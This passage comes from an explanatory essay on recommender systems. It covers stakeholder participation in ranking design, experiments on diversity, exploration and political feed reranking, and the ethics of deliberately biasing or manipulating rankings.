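| Algorithm-specific | Yes | No | +192% | −3% |
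| Cold start | No | No | +192% | −18% |
| User ownership | No | Yes | +28% | −26% |
| Universal profile | Yes | Yes | +22% | −13% |

People gained much less when they could take their history with them, though one might expect the opposite. Buhayh and colleagues think this is because some people try the niche service and then leave. Their histories have little to do with the niche, so they make its recommendations worse for those who stay. The gap was smaller with the other two algorithms, and in the book data users with niche tastes gained only 1% to 7% under any rule.

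Users with niche tastes gained in 35 of the 36 combinations of data, algorithm and rule. Niche providers gained in 23, and mainstream providers lost in 34. Buhayh and colleagues conclude that users could benefit from a choice of algorithms even if platforms refuse to transfer data.

Much of the gain behind this conclusion comes from how the simulation was set up. It counts a user as satisfied when items match her favourite genres, and the niche service shows only items in its genre. The simulation also assumes that someone will run and pay for the niche service, and it leaves out the platform's own income. Being able to choose an algorithm gives users more power, but the mainstream providers who lost had no say.

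### A vote among everyone involved

The most detailed attempt to share the decision comes from 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and canteens. Volunteers drive the food to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. A dispatcher chooses which organisation gets each donation, and on busy days makes more than 100 of these choices. About 20% of the recipients were getting 70% of the donations, partly because dispatchers tended to pick places they had used recently. Sending more food to poorer areas looked fairer but could mean longer drives for volunteers.

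Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked with the charity for a year on a recommender that would suggest recipients to the dispatcher. Three staff members took part, along with eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six people from donor organisations. They built the system in five steps:

1. Earlier interviews supplied the factors to consider, such as travel time, the poverty rate of the area and the time since the last donation.
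2. Each participant saw pairs of imaginary recipients and chose one from each pair, 40 to 50 times. Software then estimated how much weight the person gave to each factor.
3. Participants who wanted more control wrote their own scoring rules by giving points to each factor. Many then answered another set of comparisons.
4. They saw the two models side by side, without being told which was which, and picked the one that better matched their views.
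5. For each donation, everyone's chosen model ranks all the possible recipients, and the Borda rule described earlier combines the rankings.

Of the fifteen participants who got as far as choosing a model, ten chose the one learned from their comparisons and five chose the one they had written. On 50 new comparisons per person, the learned models predicted 83% of choices on average and the written ones 78%. One man kept his written rules even though the learned model predicted 90% of his choices and his rules predicted 76%. He thought policy should follow principles, not case-by-case judgements.

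The method also influenced the answers. One staff member favoured poorer areas when she wrote rules but paid more attention to travel time when she compared cases. She chose the learned model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Some participants found the comparisons emotional because they pictured real organisations, while one described writing rules as "robotic".

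Participants also decided how much each group's vote should count, and all but one thought this should depend on the group's role. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave donors the smallest share or a share tied for smallest. Each group divided its votes equally among its members, so each staff member had about five times as many votes as each person from a recipient organisation.

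The staff's first choice could still lose. If all the staff models ranked three recipients A, B, C and all the other models ranked them B, C, A, then B would win with 154 points to A's 92 and C's 54. The dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients, with their total scores and average rank in each group, and makes the final choice.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on records of 1,760 donations from 2018.

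| | Dispatchers | Combined vote |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate of recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The vote spread donations more evenly, sent more food to poorer areas and slightly shortened the drives. The dispatchers' allocations had been some distance from the Pareto frontier on these measures, so the charity could improve fairness without the longer drives it had feared.

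However, the test compared the vote with busy dispatchers, not with a formula written by an engineer. Such a formula might have done just as well, so we can't credit the gains to participation itself. Lee and colleagues also hadn't yet used the system on live donations. The test excluded recipients that were closed or didn't handle the type of food, but dispatchers may have had other good reasons for avoiding some places.

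All the participants said being included made the algorithm seem fairer. Staff discovered by taking part that they disagreed with one another about whether to favour larger or medium-sized organisations. One volunteer came to trust the charity less because she saw that its staff gave less weight than she did to poverty and access to food.

### Designing with the people affected

Voting on weights still leaves the organisers to decide what the system is for. Ekstrand and colleagues want people to take part earlier, when goals and measures are chosen. They draw on participatory design, which began when Scandinavian trade unions sought a say over technology at work. They acknowledge that power can remain uneven in such projects. A leader may choose the team and its guiding values, while ordinary participants influence the project mainly by trying out prototypes.

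In *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics*, Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald (2025) began to involve stakeholders in deciding how to evaluate recommendations at Monasterium.net, an online archive of more than 685,000 medieval charters. They held five discussions with five experts each, covering archivists, organisations that supply documents, the people who run the site, researchers and publishers.

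Most participants rejected popularity as a reason to recommend a document. One asked, "Why do I care if the charter is trending or not?", and another thought that a charter nobody had read for 150 years might be more interesting. Someone who helps run the site replied that popular documents could be useful to newcomers. The groups disagreed about whether to give every collection equal visibility or highlight the best documents. Some researchers wanted only what they had searched for, while others wanted surprises.

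These discussions produced goals that an engineer relying on click data would probably have missed. One is to check whether recommendations repeat the interests of the 19th-century scholars whose choices influenced what is now online. Another is to measure whether recommended documents end up in published research. The discussions didn't settle how much each goal should count. One proposed measure, "cross-stakeholder value alignment", is balanced performance across everyone's priorities, but someone would still have to decide what the right balance is.

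### A role for the public

Some effects reach people who would never join such a discussion. Milano and colleagues mention recommendations that spread misinformation about vaccines and so weaken a population's protection against disease. A user may like such a video, its maker may want the views and the platform may profit, so a vote among those three could easily approve recommending it. This is a good reason to let elected governments set limits that neither platforms nor their users can overturn. Lee and colleagues similarly propose limiting participants' choices to those that can be justified by principles everyone could accept.

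The case for governments setting the weights within those limits is weaker. A legislature is unlikely to know how a playlist should balance new artists against old favourites, and officials can also misjudge what people want. Lee and colleagues cite software meant to make school start times in Boston fairer, which the city dropped after residents objected that it ignored needs and constraints that mattered to them.

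### Capture, cost and missing voices

A platform that invites people to share a decision can still choose whom to invite, what to ask and whether to act on the answers. Well-organised groups, such as major record labels, could also send more representatives than unknown musicians. Giving each group a fixed share of the vote partly protects against this. In the 412 Food Rescue study, doubling the number of donors would have halved the weight of each donor's vote and left the donors' total share unchanged. But a group could gain influence by persuading the organisers to count it as two groups, as in the earlier example of separate agents for lyricists and composers.

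Participants might also misstate their views to get a better result. Lee and colleagues think this would rarely work, because each person's model votes on many future donations that nobody can predict. That is plausible for a single food pantry, but a record label with thousands of songs has a better chance of succeeding, because it can know that a rule favouring established artists would help it on average without predicting any particular playlist.

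It is harder to give everyone an equal say. Most participants at 412 Food Rescue were white, and volunteers there need a car and free time. The large share of votes for staff could also seem to favour the organisation, although participants in every group supported it because staff know the whole operation. Lee and colleagues planned to recruit more people from underrepresented groups. This would widen the range of views without changing each group's share of the vote.

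Participation also takes a lot of time. The food project needed four or five sessions per person, and eight of the 23 participants dropped out. Its models used only a handful of factors and took about five seconds to produce each set of recommendations, which is far too slow for a playlist drawn from millions of songs. Lee and colleagues accept that an organisation can decide alone when everyone agrees on the goal, such as the shortest drive. It can also collect people's models and treat them as advice. Burke and colleagues describe another option that would suit large platforms better, in which experts choose between pairs of overall results and software learns the trade-off from their choices. A streaming service could ask listeners and musicians in the same way whether a small drop in listening is worth a given rise in exposure for new artists, and would need to repeat the exercise only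 occasionally.

The most serious gap at 412 Food Rescue was that the people who eat the food did not take part. The charity had no contact details for them, and many knew little about how the food reached them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Representatives can be wrong about what others want. The charity's staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, until the volunteers' models showed that some gave equal weight to recipients' needs. Staff who speak for food recipients, or for Kiva's future borrowers, could be just as mistaken, and nobody taking part would be able to correct them.

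Milano and colleagues doubt that anyone can list everyone a recommender affects. They recommend that designers say whom they have counted and why, and leave that choice open to challenge. This gives people who were left out something specific to object to. It helps them only if they find out that the system affects them and if someone has the power to change it.

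## Does added diversity or novelty do any good?

Most large recommenders already add some diversity, usually at the re-ranking stage, and many critics want more. But people want it for different reasons, and a change that serves one purpose may do nothing for another.

### What is the variety for?

Platforms mostly want variety to keep people interested. *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?* (Bengani, Stray and Thorburn, 2023) collects the reasons companies give. Instagram wants to avoid showing several posts from the same person. TikTok mixes in videos outside a user's expressed preferences so the user can find new kinds of content. Spotify wants listeners to acquire new tastes. It also wants to spread listening across more artists, which benefits providers.

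Media scholars usually care more about the public. In *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems*, Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto (2018) distinguish three views of what diversity should do for a democracy, and each view needs its own measure.

| View | Purpose of diversity | Possible measures |
|---|---|---|
| Individual autonomy | To give people more choice | Satisfaction, awareness of the options, use of controls |
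| Deliberative | To help people understand opponents and reason with them | Engagement with opposing views, contacts across political lines |
| Adversarial | To challenge powerful groups and established beliefs | Visibility of minority voices, political participation |

A feed can satisfy one view of diversity and fail another. A feed that shows the two main parties' arguments about a tax helps readers deliberate, but it fails by the adversarial standard if it leaves out a small group that rejects the whole tax system. On the autonomy view, a reader who knows about all these opinions and prefers football has lost nothing.

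Individuals can explore more while overall demand concentrates on fewer items. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four users who at first each consume a single item, A, B, C and D respectively. A recommender then leads all four to consume A and B. Each user now consumes twice as many items, but the makers of C and D have lost their whole audience.

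### What users gain

Spotify's podcast experiment produced the opposite pattern. In spring 2019, the company showed a shelf of ten suggested podcasts to 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. One group got suggestions based on their music listening. The other got the podcasts most popular among people of their age, gender and country.

Over two weeks, the personalised shelf raised podcast streams by 28.9%, from about 77 to 99 per 1,000 users. Among people who streamed anything, the variety of categories each person heard was 11.5% lower. But people's choices differed from one another by 6.0% more, on Holtz and colleagues' measure. Listening also shifted from the most popular shows towards less popular ones.

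This experiment made recommendations follow predicted preference more closely, so it doesn't test deliberate bias towards variety. It does suggest that a service that wants each listener to hear more categories may have to accept less listening. But the drop in variety is hard to interpret, because people who started listening because of the personalised shelf streamed only about one and a half podcasts each. With so few, the variety score depends heavily on how many category labels each podcast carries, and Holtz and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the drop came from the labels.

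The effects faded quickly after the two weeks. Spotify briefly removed the shelf and later gave everyone the personalised version, so the experiment can't show what years of personalisation do. Spotify has since worked on discovery directly, for example with the steerable language model described earlier.

People can discover something without being glad of it. *Digitally nudging users to explore off-profile recommendations* (Alves, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) measured both with 1,064 users of a Brazilian book app. Everyone chose favourite genres and then saw 24 books, every second one from another genre. For about half of the participants, these books from other genres carried labels such as "Recommended by Stephen King" or a count of readers who had favourited the book that day.

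| | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Books from other genres added to reading list | 1.38 | 1.68 |
| All books added | 4.54 | 4.64 |
| Satisfaction with chosen books (out of 5) | 4.19 | 4.05 |
| Would use the app again (out of 5) | 4.48 | 4.31 |
| Found the recommendations diverse (out of 5) | 4.38 | 4.31 |

The labels led people to try other genres, but those people were slightly less satisfied with their choices and didn't find the recommendations any more diverse. Both groups saw the same kind of list, so the lower satisfaction probably came from the labels rather than from worse books. Perhaps people felt pushed, or trusted a celebrity's word and chose books that suited them less.

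The drops in satisfaction are small, and most would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for asking twelve questions. Alves and colleagues also made up the daily reader counts, and they don't know whether anyone read the books. More than 90% of participants were women, and most were keen readers. The experiment therefore gives a reason to check satisfaction when promoting unfamiliar items, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar items themselves disappoint people.

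Other work suggests that the kind of novelty matters. Alves and colleagues cite a survey of over 3,000 customers of a Chinese shopping app, in which pleasant surprise affected satisfaction more than novelty did. For example, a random book from an unfamiliar genre is novel, but a reader will enjoy it only if it also suits her taste.

People also differ in how much variety they want. Bengani and colleagues report that personalised music recommendations on Spotify raised streams by 25% among listeners with narrow tastes and by 10% among those with broad ones. A service that gave everyone the same amount of variety would probably annoy listeners with narrow tastes more.

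### Do new creators find an audience?

With exploration, as explained earlier, the first viewers bear the cost and the benefit comes later. An ordinary experiment can miss that benefit completely.

Suppose a video service lets 1% of its users explore. They sit through many weak videos and find a hundred good ones. The system can then recommend those hundred to everyone, including the users in the control group. Both groups benefit, but only the first had to sit through the weak videos, so comparing them makes exploration look like a pure loss.

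Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, solved this problem on a Google short-video service with billions of users by dividing the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users might see only one 5% of the videos, while another 5% of users see only a different 5%, so what one group discovers can't reach the other.

In one group, the service reserved some places for videos that were new or had few positive responses. A video lost access to these places once it received a set number of positive responses, and Su and colleagues counted only the responses it earned after that. This measure is fairly demanding, because a video couldn't count as a success through the platform's promotion alone.

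Over three months, about 50% more videos succeeded in the exploring group. The increase was 48% for videos with more than 10,000 later responses and 54% for those with more than 10 million. Exploration therefore found future hits as well as videos with modest audiences. Measured over seven-day periods, the gap between the groups kept widening, because creators in the exploring group started making more videos that found an audience.

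The Chinese video platform Kwai also divides both users and creators, according to *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025). It measures success by the number of new videos shown at least 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 times. This measure is easier to satisfy than Google's, since a platform can show a video 10,000 times whether or not anyone likes it.

More exposure can also encourage creators to make more content. In *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, Hu, Huang and Zhang analysed two experiments that a large Asian video platform ran in 2022. They define small creators as those with fewer than 1,000 followers, who make up about 99% of creators on the platform. According to CUHK Business School, one experiment boosted the exposure of more than 480,000 small creators and left the same number alone.

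The boosted creators got 3.7 times as much exposure as the others and gained 3.9 times as many new followers, but they made only 5.9% more videos, with no loss of quality. Creators who already had more viewers responded most, so such a boost may do least for complete beginners.

Both groups of creators were competing for the same viewers, so the boosted group may have taken some of its exposure from the control group. The difference between the groups would then be larger than the gain from boosting all small creators at once, since they would also compete with each other for the extra places.

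### What happens to viewers and to the platform

The same platform also tested how much viewers value small creators' videos by removing half of those videos from some viewers' recommendations. Average viewing time rose by 0.33%. But the most active viewers watched less, which Hu and colleagues attribute to these viewers' stronger taste for variety. Casual viewers watched more when a larger share of their recommendations came from established creators.

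For a week in January 2021, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues hid a random 15% of a large video platform's most popular creators from a tenth of its users, as they report in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*. Those users spent 1.34% less time watching than a control group, but uploaded 2.71% more videos. Zeng and colleagues suggest that seeing many popular creators discourages ordinary people from posting because they think they can't compete.

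In both experiments, popular creators held the average viewer's attention better. Whether a platform should still show fewer of them depends on how much it values an extra upload compared with an extra minute of viewing. Zeng and colleagues estimate that the extra uploads are worth more for several groups of users. But the new videos attracted no more engagement than usual, and a week is too short to show whether people kept posting.

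Google's results seem to suggest the opposite. In a separate four-week test, Su and colleagues hid a random share of all videos from each user in one group. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over the weeks and was larger when more videos were hidden. They infer that exploration eventually benefits users by enlarging the stock of videos with an audience, which keeps people satisfied.

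This is compatible with Hu and colleagues' result, because Google hid videos of every kind, including ones that users would have loved, while the Asian platform hid only those by small creators. The measures also differ, since a person can watch for slightly longer and be less satisfied (see the earlier discussion of moreish content). But the difference weakens Su and colleagues' inference. Although losing random videos from the whole catalogue harms users, adding the particular videos found by exploration may not help them equally.

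A more direct test supports their conclusion. For six weeks, Su and colleagues gave a small group of users a ranking that accounted for the uncertainty of each prediction, so less familiar videos sometimes came first. The number of topics each person responded to positively rose by 1.25%. The number of satisfied daily users also rose, but a model trained on survey answers predicted who was satisfied, so this result depends on how good that model is. Exploration can therefore do more good than harm within weeks if the system chooses the uncertain videos well.

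### Effects that come late or fade

Short tests can miss benefits that build up slowly, as with exploration, and can mistake a passing reaction for a lasting one. Alves and colleagues cite a study in which a music service set unfamiliar genres as the default. The effect of the default soon faded, although listeners' tastes moved somewhat towards the new genre.

The recommender reacts too. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment on a short-video platform whose average user gets about 400 videos a day. A campaign changed at most one recommendation in 400, but during the campaign week total use rose by about 2% and use at night by nearly 15%. Higher engagement lasted several weeks. The authors attribute this to the system learning from people's responses to the changed videos and adjusting the rest of the feed.

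A platform that looked only at total use would count this as a success, but the rise in night use could mean lost sleep. The result also suggests that the effect of adding a little variety is hard to measure, because the feed people end up with may differ from the intended one in many other ways.

Platforms can watch for late reactions by keeping some users, called a holdout group, on the old version for months. But if the old and new versions draw on the same videos, users in the holdout group still benefit from what others have discovered. A holdout group also can't show how creators would behave if every user had the new version.

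### Can a different feed reduce political hostility?

Most tests of diversity meant to benefit the public have concerned American politics. Many people feared that social media surround users with people who agree with them, making users hate the other side. Researchers call dislike of the opposing party's supporters affective polarization. They often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

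In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 presidential election to cut what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. These users saw more from sources on the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of political attitudes, including dislike of opponents and belief in false claims, changed detectably.

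A later experiment chose posts by their content instead of by who had posted them. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 users of X for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

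The experiment worked as follows:

1. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it appeared.
2. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence. It flagged posts with at least four of them, which made up about a tenth of an average feed.
3. After three days without changes, the extension moved the flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their usual feeds.
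4. After another seven days, participants rated the opposing party's supporters again.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other side than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American attitudes. The true effects could be much smaller or larger, since the margin of error for the warmer group runs from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. Participants also felt less angry and sad while reading the calmer feed, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey.

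Rates of liking and reposting didn't change significantly. Both were a little lower in the calmer feed (4.2% instead of 5.0% for likes, and 0.5% instead of 0.7% for reposts), so a larger study might find that it slightly reduces engagement on the platform.

Several things could explain the difference between the Facebook and X results. A source that shares a user's politics may post mostly about family or sport, so showing less from it removes little hostility. The X experiment removed about 90% of the most hostile posts. Its participants were also selected because they saw a fair amount of politics, and they reported their views the day after it ended, when any effect should have been strongest. The experiment therefore didn't show whether the change would last.

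### Five alternative rankings over six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They held a competition for better ranking rules, then tested three of the entries and two rules of their own on Facebook, Reddit and X. The 9,386 participants used a browser extension between September 2024 and February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings.

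The table gives the change in an index of affective polarization, in standard deviations (SD). The index combines thermometer ratings with how comfortable people would be having friends from the other party.

| Ranking rule | Change in polarization (SD) |
|---|---|
| Move up posts that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Do the same, and move down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
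| Replace some posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
| Replace political posts with ones that both parties' supporters should value | Not significant |
| Add news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 |
| All five combined | −0.027 |

These effects are very small by the usual convention. The combined effect corresponds to a drop of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, partly because people cooled towards their own side. An effect this small is easy to miss, so the results don't necessarily contradict the earlier one from Facebook.

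Chance could also explain this. Stray and colleagues chose ten main outcomes in advance, and only three changed significantly. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% level, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. However, all five rules moved polarization in the same direction, and the change was close in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found, which makes a real effect more likely.

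Adding news reduced hostility as much as any other rule, but readers knew no more about the news afterwards. This is puzzling because, on the deliberative view, diverse news should make people both better informed and more tolerant. None of the rules affected well-being, empathy with opponents or support for political violence, though people became slightly more trusting in general.

Users with the calmer feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 SD), mostly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news upsets people and that surprises about their opponents can be unpleasant. The new posts may also have displaced ones from accounts that users had chosen to follow. Moving hostile posts down and constructive ones up reduced polarization without significantly worsening users' experiences, so on these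 results it looks like the better option for them.

The platforms lost little usage. Participants spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. X's own ranking may not have been on the Pareto frontier, since a different ranking produced less hostility and more use. The extension worked only on desktop computers, though, and most people use social media on their phones.

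Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, because creators would adapt and calmer users would share calmer posts. That is plausible but untested. Creators might also learn to write posts that score well for compassion but are just as hostile.

A few smaller studies test other public benefits. In an online experiment in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* (2026), a ranking designed to bridge divides sometimes brought liberals and conservatives closer together, and a different ranking made their factual judgements more accurate. In *Value-Based Nudging in News Recommender Systems*, Modre, Neidhardt and Nalis found that their 117 participants were more likely to choose an article with a different perspective when a label presented diverse reading as a social norm. Telling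 participants about their own one-sided reading made no significant difference. These were choices in a survey, and they may not carry over to what people read every day.

### Who might be losing unnoticed

Giving a new creator a place in a feed takes that place from someone else. The experiments with small creators measured what the boosted creators gained, but none reports how the income or output of the displaced creators changed. The loss may hardly matter to stars with millions of views, but if the displaced creators had only a few thousand followers, the policy could have just moved hardship from one struggling group to another.

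The effect on the first viewers of unsuccessful videos is equally hard to see. Su and colleagues report that users as a whole became more satisfied, but an average can hide a minority who see far more than their share of bad videos. A platform could easily check for such a minority, since it knows who saw which videos.

The political experiments also did not test the adversarial view of diversity. They measured whether Democrats and Republicans felt warmer towards each other, not whether minority voices reached more people. These two aims may even conflict, because a rule that favours posts that supporters of both parties value is likely to leave out a small movement that both dislike, making it harder for that movement's supporters to be heard than before.

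## When is it ethical to bias a ranking on purpose?

Good evidence that a bias helps some people and leaves others slightly worse off doesn't settle whether a platform may add it, or whether it must. Golden and Danks asked this about TikTok in *Ethical Obligations to Provide Novelty* (2021). TikTok's For You feed, which picks short videos for each user, seemed rather repetitive, and the company was getting bad press for it. A "novelty bias" would deliberately mix in new or different videos that the system expects the user to enjoy less.

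Their argument has five steps:

1. A novelty bias affects users, creators and TikTok. Users may value novelty and come across useful ideas, but they also see videos they are less likely to enjoy. Creators may gain attention and income, or lose part of their preferred audience. TikTok gains when people join, stay and take part, and it loses from bad publicity.
2. Users and creators are free to leave, so TikTok has no special moral obligations to them.
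3. TikTok's own interests still depend on keeping both groups, so it should care about what they value.
4. Whether creators gain depends largely on whether users do.
5. TikTok therefore ethically ought to add a novelty bias if users and creators gain from it, and only then.

They allow an exception if bad publicity would affect TikTok much more than a change in engagement would. Presumably TikTok should then add novelty even if users and creators gain nothing.

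Golden and Danks assume the freedom to leave and do not settle how much either group gains. Scalvini's *Making Sense of Responsibility* (2023) gives a reason to doubt that assumption about users. Drawing on 40 in-depth interviews, it describes an algorithm that feeds people similar videos, which they highly appreciate.

### Are users and creators free to leave?

Even if users can easily leave TikTok, it might still have special obligations to them. A patient can change doctors whenever she likes, but until she does, her doctor must put her health ahead of a drug company's commission. The doctor has this duty because she relies on his judgement, and a TikTok user may rely on the feed in a similar but weaker way.

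Leaving may not be easy either. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to switch off TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students had reason to answer honestly, because the researchers would later draw an offer at random and make it only to students whose answers showed they would accept it. The table gives the average for current users.

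| Who switches off for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student, while the researchers also ask other participants at her university | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participants at her university, including her | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user wanted to keep the app as long as everyone else had it, but would have paid for everyone to give it up together. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a "product market trap". Users who stayed on a platform they wished did not exist most often gave fear of missing out as their main reason, including 40% of those on TikTok and 76% of those on Instagram.

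The trap may be smaller than estimated from the payments. By this measure, 60% of TikTok users would have been better off without the app on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Some users who like the app might still want to take a four-week break from it together. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%, so the two measures don't differ in a consistent direction. The students were also choosing whether to have the app at all, not how it should rank videos.

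The experiment does show that people can keep using a platform without being glad it exists. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) adds that dissatisfied users may stay on a social network for fear of losing their audience and relationships. Many instead keep accounts on several networks, as large numbers of Twitter users did when they partly moved to Bluesky.

Creators can find it even harder to leave a platform, because they can't take their followers with them. After Nepal banned TikTok, people surveyed for *Regulating Social Media* (2025) said other platforms didn't favour emerging artists and businesses in the same way. One recalled a clothing shop that had earned a good income by promoting its goods on TikTok.

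All the students in the American experiment were adults. A fourteen-year-old can delete an app as easily as they can, but she has less practice at noticing how a feed affects her, and most of her classmates may use the app.

If people can't easily leave TikTok, two steps of the argument weaken. TikTok may owe its users more than Golden and Danks suppose, and it has less to gain from looking after them, since a user who dislikes the feed will probably stay anyway.

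### What if only one side gains?

Under Golden and Danks's rule, TikTok ought not to add a bias unless both users and creators gain. Suppose a novelty bias makes users slightly less satisfied, costing TikTok 1 unit of profit, but makes creators much better off, earning TikTok 3. The rule forbids this bias because users don't gain, but TikTok would be 2 units better off with it. Since the argument for the rule rests on TikTok's interests, its premises support adding a bias whenever TikTok profits, whether or not both groups gain. The exception for bad publicity fits this profit-based reasoning better than the stated conclusion does.

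Golden and Danks largely avoid the conflict by assuming that creators benefit when users do. That is plausible up to a point, since a video that nobody enjoys won't win its maker a lasting audience. But in the experiments on a large Asian video platform described earlier, a boost helped small creators, while the average viewer watched slightly longer when the platform showed fewer of those creators' videos. Creators' interests can also conflict with one another.

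The argument leaves out people outside the platform. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*, found a similar gap in research centred on users. Golden and Danks improve on that research by including creators. But among the students who didn't use TikTok, 83% would have paid to have it switched off across their campus, so a platform can affect people who don't use it. For example, users and creators might both enjoy a novel kind of video that encourages dangerous driving. The rule would be safer if it also required that the bias not seriously harm anyone else.

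### Can self-interest support an ethical "ought"?

Kant described a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He does the right thing, but he would have no reason to do it if cheating paid better. This argument gives TikTok the same kind of reason to care about its users. If the company found that a dull feed kept people watching longer, users would have no grounds for complaint under this argument.

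One could reply that TikTok's managers have an ethical duty to serve its investors by honest means. That would turn a business reason into a moral one, but they would owe that duty to the investors, and users would benefit only by luck.

A better basis is the ordinary duty to help people when doing so requires little sacrifice. If novelty makes users and creators better off and TikTok loses nothing, refusing it would be hard to defend. This duty supports the "if" in Golden and Danks's conclusion without assuming that anyone is free to leave, but it doesn't support the "only if", because a platform may have other good reasons for a bias that doesn't benefit its users.

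### Other reasons for a bias

One reason to bias a ranking is the user's own good, even when she hasn't asked for help. Axios' *TikTok tackles filter bubbles* (2021) reports that in December 2021 TikTok was testing ways to avoid showing similar videos one after another when each is harmless alone but the sequence could be a problem, such as videos about extreme dieting. A user who watches every such video would probably be shown fewer than her behaviour suggests she wants.

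The obvious objection is that this is paternalism, meaning interference with a person's choices for her own good. Supporters can answer that the platform only nudges her. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a change in how options are presented that predictably affects behaviour without forbidding any option or changing financial incentives much. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, and at first sight, moving a video down a feed is one too.

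The comparison works less well as catalogues grow. Cake on the bottom shelf is still easy to see, but demoting a video from third place to three-thousandth resembles banning it, because the video practically disappears for anyone who doesn't know to search for it.

The objection also depends on whose idea of the user's good the platform follows. If a user has said she wants fewer diet videos but keeps watching them, ranking them lower helps her do what she has decided. If she has said nothing, the platform could ask her. Replacing her celebrity gossip with opera because the platform thinks opera is better for her is much harder to defend, since it rests on the platform's taste, which she may not share.

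Providers' claims can also justify biasing a ranking, but as argued earlier, providers have a stronger claim to fair consideration than to a particular number of listeners.

A bias can also produce a public good, which benefits people whether or not they contribute to it. Suppose 1,000 listeners each hear a few untested songs, which lowers each listener's enjoyment by 1 point, and the good songs they discover later raise every listener's enjoyment by 5 points. Each listener gains 4 points overall. A listener who refuses the untested songs still gains almost 5 points, because the other 999 do the testing, but if everyone refuses, nobody discovers anything. A small bias in everyone's list can therefore be in everyone's interest, even though each listener would rather be exempt.

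A platform may also need to make up for its own past bias. Correcting skewed data isn't deliberate bias, but it may not be enough. Suppose a service has spent a year hiding a singer's songs because her label wouldn't pay for promotion. When it stops, she has fewer fans than she would have had, so an accurate prediction may still place her low. Giving her extra exposure would be deliberate bias, and the natural point to stop would be when she has made up roughly the audience she lost.

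### When does a bias become manipulation?

A bias with a good purpose can still be manipulative. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, which interferes with a person's decision without her knowing it. The political theorist Robert Goodin required the influence to be deceptive and to lead her to act against her presumed will. A broader version of the view counts hidden influence as manipulation even if it leaves her no worse off. Suppose a music service infers that a listener wants to exercise more, and quietly fills her evening playlist with fast songs so that she will go for a run. She may be glad she ran and still object when she learns that the service was steering her.

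Sunstein thinks hiddenness is too vague a concept to define manipulation. A government that puts a graphic warning on cigarette packets doesn't explain the psychology that makes the warning work, yet few people would call the influence hidden. The reply is that smokers can correctly guess who put the warning there and why. If smokers learned that drinks companies had bribed officials to require it, hoping they would switch to alcohol, they could reasonably feel manipulated by the same picture.

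On this account, a platform can avoid manipulating people without publishing its code, but its purposes must be roughly the ones users assume. Most listeners would be surprised to learn that the service chose a song because the label accepted a lower royalty, but not that a playlist avoids repetition.

Hidden influence is more worrying when it exploits a weakness, and worse still when it targets a particular person's weakness. A recommender may have enough data to do this. For instance, it could detect that one user regrets what she buys after midnight, and wait until then to show her the most expensive products.

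Other philosophers argue that manipulation can be open, and one account describes it as careless influence. A platform might announce that it promotes whatever keeps people watching. Users would know its purpose, but the platform would still be influencing them without caring whether they had good reason to watch. If this account is right, a platform can disclose its purpose and still be manipulating people.

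### What "recommended for you" promises

A heading such as "Recommended for you" suggests to the user that somebody chose the items with her interests in mind. If three of the ten songs are there because a label paid, the heading misleads her about those three, even if she enjoys them.

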